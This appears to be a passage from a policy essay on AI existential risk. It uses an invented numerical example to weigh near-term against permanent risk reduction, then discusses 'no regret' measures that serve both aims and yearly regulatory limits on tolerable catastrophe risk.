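In an invented example, risk A is a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of existential catastrophe that lasts for 20 years, and risk B is a 0.05 per cent yearly chance that never ends. Taken separately, A adds up to a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while B adds up to 1 per cent over the first 20 years and 63 per cent over 2,000 years.

Suppose people can halve A for its 20 years, halve B for 20 years, or halve B permanently. The table gives the reduction in total risk from each option, in percentage points.

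| Measure | First 20 years, each risk alone | 2,000 years, each risk alone | 2,000 years, both risks present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A for 20 years | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Halve B for 20 years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Halve B for good | 0.5 | 23.9 | 21.6 |

The figures in the last column are smaller because humanity may survive one danger and then face the other. Halving B for 20 years achieves only about a tenth as much as halving A, even though B is more than six times as large as A over 2,000 years. Working on B is better only if the measure lasts longer.

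Because B's yearly risk is a tenth of A's, halving it has to last ten times as long, or about 200 years, to do as much good as halving A's. That is demanding, since even the US Constitution, which has been amended many times, has been in force for only a little longer. Most measures also weaken gradually. If a measure halved B's risk at first but its effect faded by 2 per cent a year, it would do as much good as a full halving that lasted 50 years, or about a quarter of the good of halving A's risk.

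Cost and the chance of success can change the order again. The next table shows the results over 2,000 years, assuming both risks are present.

| Measure | Chance of success | Cost | Expected reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A for 20 years | 50% | $1 billion | 0.86 points |
| Halve B for 20 years | 50% | $1 billion | 0.08 |
| Halve B for good | 10% | $1 billion | 2.2 |
| Halve B for good | 1% | $1 billion | 0.22 |
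| Halve B for good | 10% | $10 billion | 0.22 |

At equal cost, the permanent measure is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 4 per cent. If it costs ten times as much, that chance must be above about 40 per cent. People can estimate the chance of halving a risk for 20 years from experience with other regulations, but nobody has much experience of reducing a risk for 2,000 years. The argument from uncertainty is therefore most convincing when it is about whether a measure will last.

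The example also helps to assess another argument for near-term priority, that humanity has to survive the near term before it can face the long run. Suppose people can work on only one risk at a time, and both efforts would succeed. If they halve A now and start on B in 20 years, the total risk over 2,000 years falls by 24.1 percentage points. If they permanently halve B now and never deal with A, it falls by 21.6 points. Starting with A reduces the total more because A will be over in 20 years, while delaying work on B until then adds very little risk.

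This assumes that people can still fix B later. The researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Price quotes, point out that present decisions about a technology can heavily constrain future ones. For example, once every hospital and power company relies on agents that nobody can inspect, replacing them may be far more expensive than choosing better ones now. It is better to start with B if the chance of losing the opportunity to fix it within the 20 years is above about 11 per cent. So the argument for putting near-term survival first supports delaying work on dangers that people can deal with later, but not on decisions that they may soon be unable to reverse.

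### Measures that serve both aims

People don't always have to choose between reducing A and reducing B. A measure that cut A by only a quarter but also permanently lowered B by 5 per cent would reduce the total risk over 2,000 years by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for halving A alone.

The philosophers Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, compare the problem to that of a chemical company, which has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its business model may fail. Competent managers would plan for both and match the effort to each risk. Sætra and Danaher recommend a risk matrix, a chart that places each danger by its likelihood and impact. They stress that recognising a risk doesn't always require strong action, since an organisation can decide to tolerate it for now.

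A matrix would make disagreements easier to see, but likelihood and impact are not enough to set priorities. In the example above, a measure that halves B for 20 years and one that halves it permanently would both target the same point on the chart. Choosing between them would also require estimates of how much each measure would reduce the danger and for how long. Sætra and Danaher do include the scope for better control among the things to assess beforehand.

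AI in public infrastructure is one example of how near-term and long-run risks can overlap. A water company might gradually lose control of its system as it relies more on AI. Much less probably, a runaway AI might use the system to poison people. Requiring that staff be able to run the plant by hand would help in both cases, and also in an ordinary software failure tomorrow.

According to Sætra and Danaher, Stix and Maas suggest that the two camps could cooperate on a few shared concerns, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* has a longer list of "no regret" policies, which should help whether or not AI turns out to be normal, including whistleblower protection, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar recommendation,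 though it assumes that AI could transform society within ten years in ways nobody can now predict. It argues that governments should build the capacity to respond before they know what they will face.

Emphasising near-term issues may also win more public support for such policies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. A law to protect workers could require companies to keep records that would later help investigators understand a loss of control over an AI system.

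Experts don't agree on which danger to address first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that each expert in the Delphi study chose three areas of greatest concern for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. Both could do harm soon and contribute to an existential catastrophe, so measures against them are promising candidates for cooperation.

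Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. Letting anyone download models would weaken the largest companies' hold on the market and give defenders better tools, but it might make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise won't work here, and they recommend cautiously supporting wide access for now while preparing to change course.

A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that trying to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation gains at most a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. It recommends instead helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair their security flaws, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It acknowledges that governments have done little of this so far. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to make repairs, so combining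 temporary restrictions with stronger defences may work better than either alone.

Some people will refuse to cooperate at all. The linguist Emily Bender, cited by Sætra and Danaher, says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. But people can vote for the same reporting law without agreeing about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years.

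### Yearly limits on tolerable risk

A government could set a limit on the yearly risk of AI catastrophe and require developers to stay below it, instead of dividing a budget between near-term and long-run risks. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they set goals for how rare serious reactor accidents should be. A yearly limit helps with long-run risk because it applies to every generation for as long as it remains in force, so nobody has to forecast what AI will be like in the year 3000.

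The limit has to be much stricter for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose each nuclear reactor is allowed up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. With 400 reactors, the chance of at least one accident in a century could then be as high as 33 per cent. A country might accept this for an accident that it could contain, but not for extinction. A limit on existential risk from AI would therefore have to cover all AI systems together and be divided among their developers.

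A government can set a yearly limit on risk by working backwards from the total risk it is willing to accept. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the yearly limit would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for a century, or about 1 in 100,000 for a thousand years. If five developers shared the thousand-year limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, that rate is about one per 10 million flights. But he doesn't say what would count as a flight for AI. Applied to each year of AI use, the limit would allow a 0.01 per cent risk over a thousand years, but applied to each run of an agent, it would be far too loose for a technology in such heavy use.

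Even the yearly version of the limit, 1 in 10 million, would be far below the risk that forecasters currently expect. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave a median forecast equivalent to about 0.0016 per cent a year, roughly 160 times higher than the limit. A government that adopted this limit and accepted the sceptics' forecast would have to stop or greatly change the development of advanced AI. Many people would reject that because of the benefits they expect from AI, so the choice of limit can't be purely technical.

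No developer could prove compliance from experience, since by the 3/n rule this would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Engineers would have to estimate the risk from the ways a system could fail and the reliability of each safeguard, allowing for flaws that could defeat several safeguards at once. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while the agency's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 launches. Shuttles were lost on two of the program's 135 flights. A regulator would therefore need its own estimates, or direct access to a developer's engineers, before accepting that a system met the limit.
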